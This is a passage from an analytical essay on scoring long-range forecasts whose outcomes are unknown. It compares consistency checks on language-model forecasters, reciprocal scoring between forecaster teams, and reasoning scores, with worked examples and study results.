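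These differences could be due to how the outcomes are distributed. A forecaster who moves from the crowd's 10% to 2% can improve their Brier score by only about 0.01 but can worsen it by 0.15, so the biggest differences in accuracy are among bad forecasts. With citations, the biggest differences are among successes, because no project can have fewer than zero but a few have thousands. Replication has only two outcomes, and each occurs about half the time. If this explanation is right, the EQMs' success at screening is partly due to the use of the Brier score, and a different measure of success might show a different pattern. For example, a government that most wants to find the one memo that spotted a real danger needs a score that distinguishes the best memos from good ones.

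### Judgments about unfamiliar situations

Grant review resembles long-range forecasting in some ways, since panels assess proposed research and wait years for the results. But reviewers can learn from the many thousands of similar projects the NIH has funded. Evidence about how well people judge unfamiliar kinds of work is more useful for forecasts of unprecedented events.

The competition for software includes one such change. Its claims came from SCORE in the first two rounds and from a separate project on health behaviour in the third. In the third round, the claims that the software rated in the top fifth still replicated more often than those in the bottom fifth (61% against 29%). But the software's probabilities became less accurate, and only eight of the 15 teams did better than a constant forecast of 50%. Every team in the second round had done so, although six of the third-round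 teams were new to the competition. The Center for Open Science thinks the teams may have relied on the earlier replication rates of 52% and 55%, when the new rate was 46%. Chance may also have contributed, because the third round had only 41 claims.

In a new field, a reasoning score might likewise still rank rationales sensibly without showing how accurate they are. That would be good enough for screening, but it would not help much with the extinction question, where the dispute is largely about the base rate and nobody will publish the correct rate afterwards.

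Human judges have had even more trouble with new settings. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* summarises earlier projects in which prediction markets correctly classified 73% of 103 published findings. When researchers instead asked experts whether established theories would hold in a new context, surveys and markets were right on only 50% of 22 tests, no better than chance. This is probably the closest of all these cases to a forecast about advanced AI, because the experts had to judge how far existing knowledge applied to untried conditions. Even so, they were predicting ordinary social-science experiments and had read hundreds of papers on the subject.

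## Consistency checks and predictions of other forecasters as alternative scores

Grant panels, conference reviewers and intelligence assessors all score work by reading it. Two other methods can score forecasts without anyone reading the arguments behind them, even when the questions never resolve. Consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers with one another, and reciprocal scoring compares them with the answers of other skilled forecasters. If either method worked well enough, a government might not need to score reasoning.

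### How a contradiction loses money

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 4% chance of happening by 2050 and a 3% chance by 2100. Anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first.

At those probabilities, the forecaster should be willing to buy a ticket for $4 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens by 2050, and to sell a ticket for $3 that pays $100 if it happens by 2100. A trader who takes the other side of both deals collects $1 immediately, and the forecaster can never win it back.

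| What happens | 2050 ticket | 2100 ticket | Forecaster's total, including the $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | Receives $100 | Pays $100 | −$1 |
| Catastrophe between 2051 and 2100 | Nothing | Pays $100 | −$101 |
| No catastrophe by 2100 | Nothing | Nothing | −$1 |

Nobody has to place or settle these bets. The contradiction is visible on the day of the forecast, so the method suits questions about 2100.

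Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency. They imagine a market that starts at the forecaster's probabilities and pays traders by the logarithmic score. If the forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the most a trader can be sure of making is

profit = −2 × ln(√(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b))

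Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give a profit of about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of that size or larger as a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but they give a profit of about 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

Even so, the threshold is too lenient for rare catastrophes. The same method gives a profit of only 0.0007 for the forecaster who said 4% for 2050 and 3% for 2100, so that contradiction would pass. With 3% for 2100, the 2050 forecast would have to reach about 7.3% to fail. Someone who gave both XPT medians, answering 3% to one wording of the extinction question and 0.38% to another, would fail only narrowly, at 0.013. An organiser could set a stricter threshold, but it would also penalise people for harmless rounding on ordinary questions.

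### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from two forecasting platforms and 1,000 that software had written from news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024. For each of ten rules of probability, they generated sets of related questions and asked the model each question separately. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with worse Brier scores.

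| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event cannot be likelier than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chance of "A or B" lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
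| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Checks based on the rules for conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. The check that catches the 4% and 3% forecaster predicted it much less well, and on the news questions, models that broke the rule about opposites more badly tended to be slightly more accurate.

These correlations compare whole forecasters, so the closest equivalent is the EQMs' 0.51 for forecasters, though that figure comes from people. The models varied widely in ability, which makes almost any sensible measure correlate with accuracy. Error rates on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the combined checks. Much of what the checks detect may therefore be general ability. There were also few models. With 15 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% confidence interval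 from about zero to 0.8.

The researchers then tried to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. They asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and used a program to adjust its answers to remove the trader's profit. This made the model more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can satisfy several of the rules by answering 50% to every question.

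Training models for accuracy and then testing their consistency has worked better. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles up to April 2025. They trained a small language model on it, rewarding correct answers and well-judged probabilities on questions with known outcomes. They did not reward consistency, but they report large improvements on consistency tests for long-term predictions.

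The two experiments suggest that consistency is a by-product of forecasting well and that forcing a forecaster to be consistent achieves little. The second experiment is encouraging about long horizons, because training on short-term questions made the model's long-term answers more consistent. But it does not show that those answers became more accurate, since training could have just made the model less erratic, so that it gave the same wrong answer each time.

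The evidence about people is harder to interpret. In the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues, the nuclear specialists were more consistent and more accurate, but they also knew more about the subject.

### Consistent and wrong

Both sides of the extinction dispute pass the obvious consistency checks. In the XPT medians for AI, each group's risk estimate rises from 2030 to 2050 to 2100, and neither group rates extinction as more likely than catastrophe. More checks would not help decide between them, because two forecasters who start from different annual risks can each give forecasts for every year of the century without contradicting themselves.

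Consistency checks are a good way to find careless forecasters, but they can't show which of several careful ones is better. They also require several related forecasts from the same source, so they can't be used on a memo with a single probability. Software can put hundreds of questions to a language model in separate sessions, but a person who has just said 4% for 2050 will remember that answer when asked about 2100 and can make the second consistent with it.

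Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can see whether the models that were most consistent in 2024 were also the most accurate about events up to four years away.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method that replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts:

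1. An organiser recruits people with strong records on questions that have resolved.
2. The organiser divides them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other.
3. Each person researches the question, discusses it with teammates and submits a forecast.
4. The organiser takes the median forecast of each team and pays people more the closer they came to the *other* team's median.

The teams get their scores within days, even on a question about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the method as relying on a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

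Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on any of several answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they settle on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the work, and that anyone who does the work will arrive at the same answer, they can win only by saying 500 million.

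The paper also has a more formal model, in which forecasters care both about being right and about the prize. If α is the weight a forecaster puts on the truth and π is the weight of the prize, the best forecast to submit is

(α × own estimate + π × expected median of the others) / (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster receives an independent, unbiased clue about the truth and knows nothing else. Her best guess about the others' estimates is therefore her own estimate, so she should report it honestly.

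### The experiment

Karger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary scoring in June 2021. They recruited people online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks away, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They told one group that the five people closest to the actual results would win $100 each, and another that the five closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters would win. In a control group, five people won at random. The table gives the median error in each group, in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower is better.

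| Group | People | Error of central estimate | Error over the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on actual results | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on actual results (p = 0.40). On the full range, it did somewhat worse (p = 0.03) but still clearly better than no incentive. This is good evidence that people will work about as hard to match a skilled panel as to predict the actual results. But it is weak evidence about contested questions, because nobody had much reason to think superforecasters would be badly wrong about the price of oil.

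In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams had not communicated, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both were also wrong on a question that could be checked, with a median forecast of 280,000 deaths in 2020 without new policies when the actual number was just under 379,000.

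### The forecaster who believes 20%

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards forecasters who disagree with the panel for reporting the answer they expect from the panel instead of their own. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 20% and expects the other team's median to be 3%. The organiser pays $300 minus $1 for each squared percentage point of distance from that median. If the median is 3%, she earns $300 − 17² = $11 for answering 20% and the full $300 for answering 3%.

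The formal model gives the same result once its assumption about shared clues is dropped. If the dissenter cares equally about the truth and the prize, she should submit 11.5%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her, she should submit 4.7%. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to encourage effort, but large prizes also move a dissenter's submission further from what she believes.

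They reply that this is a reason to choose the panel carefully. If the people on the other team have excellent records, she has little reason to expect them to be biased. They answer the problem of private information similarly. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she can safely use it. In an anonymous survey after the second study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and put the average difference at about 15%.

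This reply is fairly convincing for COVID-19 policies. It is much weaker for AI, where the forecasters have mostly read the same arguments and disagree about how much weight they deserve. Even a forecaster who finds a new article must persuade about half the team before the median moves. In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues say the method fails if teams can guess each other's views from their reputations. Anyone entering a new tournament on AI extinction can now look up the XPT medians.

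That later paper contains a better solution, called shadowing. Organisers ask each person for two numbers, their own forecast and their prediction of the other team's. The dissenter can then honestly answer 20% to the first question and 3% to the second. But the score applies only to the second answer, so it measures how well she understands her colleagues. Her 20% forecast stays unscored until the question resolves.

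### Scoring explanations by their effect on readers

Karger and colleagues would extend the method to rationales. Teams would judge each other's explanations and predict each other's judgments of which were most insightful. The paper also defines a score for how much an explanation helps its readers. If a reader's forecast was p before reading and q afterwards, and the outcome is y (1 or 0), the explanation earns

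(p − y)² − (q − y)²

averaged over all readers. An explanation that moves a reader from 10% to 20% earns 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 if the event happens and 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 if it does not. This rewards writers for making readers more accurate, and a persuasive but misleading writer loses points.

A question about 2100 has no known outcome y to score against. An organiser could substitute the other team's median, but every good argument for an unusual view would then lose points. If the median is 3% and an essay moves a reader from 3% to 10%, the essay scores 0 − 0.07² = −0.0049, whether or not 10% is closer to the truth. The alternative is to reward any movement, which rewards persuasion. Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They expect predictions of other people's forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly over time than forecasts of events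 do, but they present this as a projection and have no long-range data to support it.

### What predicting others showed in the XPT

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. In its announcement of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The announcement does not include the strength of this relationship.

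A supporter of the 0.38% estimate could argue that people who understand everyone's views have weighed the arguments more fairly. But the pattern could also arise if everyone misjudged others to the same degree. Suppose the true median is 1%, and each participant guesses halfway between it and their own forecast. Someone who forecasts 0.1% guesses 0.55%, which is 0.45 points too low. Someone who forecasts 20% guesses 10.5%, which is 9.5 points too high. Both have made the same mistake, but the first looks far better at predicting others when errors are measured in percentage points. Measuring errors as ratios would shrink the difference without removing it.

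Participants' accuracy on real events had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so it doesn't support the first reading. On this evidence, whom to trust seems to depend on whether we judge forecasters by how well they predict each other or by how well they predict events.

### What a reasoning score could add

| | Consistency checks | Reciprocal scoring | Reasoning scores |
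|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Several related forecasts from one source | Skilled teams that do not know each other's answers | A written rationale and a judge |
| What it can detect | Numbers that contradict one another | Forecasts far from those of skilled peers | Ignored evidence, double counting, words that conflict with the number |
| Easiest way to cheat | Adjust the numbers in a spreadsheet | Look up the consensus, or agree on an answer with a friend on the other team | Imitate rationales that score well |
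| Longest test against real outcomes | Months | Less than four weeks | Months |

Consistency checks, comparison with other forecasters, and reasoning scores have not passed a test over decades, so none can be preferred for its long record. A reasoning score can add something because neither of the other methods involves examining the evidence. For example, a forecaster might count three news stories about one report as three separate findings. Her probabilities could still be consistent across dates, and they would also match her teammates' median if they had made the same mistake. Someone would have to read her rationale to notice the error.

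Reasoning scores are also the only one of the three that could reward a dissenter for a good argument. The forecaster who believes 20% loses money under reciprocal scoring however good her argument is, but a judge can give that argument full marks. This advantage depends on the rubric. The EQMs, for example, give credit for agreeing with a teammate, which again favours the majority.

Reciprocal scoring may need a reasoning score to work. Karger and colleagues worry that teams will settle for lazy answers, and one remedy they propose is a contest within each team for the best rationale, with outside judges scoring creativity, logic and factual accuracy. The judges only have to recognise who has put in effort, not who is right about extinction. That is close to the screening task that reasoning scores do best.

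A reasoning score also adds less to the other scores the more it overlaps with them. Suppose two scores each have a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy. If their correlation with each other is 0.2, the best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy, but if it is 0.8, the figure is only 0.42 and the second score is hardly worth collecting. Researchers could estimate the overlap from the XPT, whose participants forecast the same risks for three dates, predicted one another's views and wrote rationales. The 38 resolved questions would then give a first indication of which combination of scores correlated with accuracy over almost three years.
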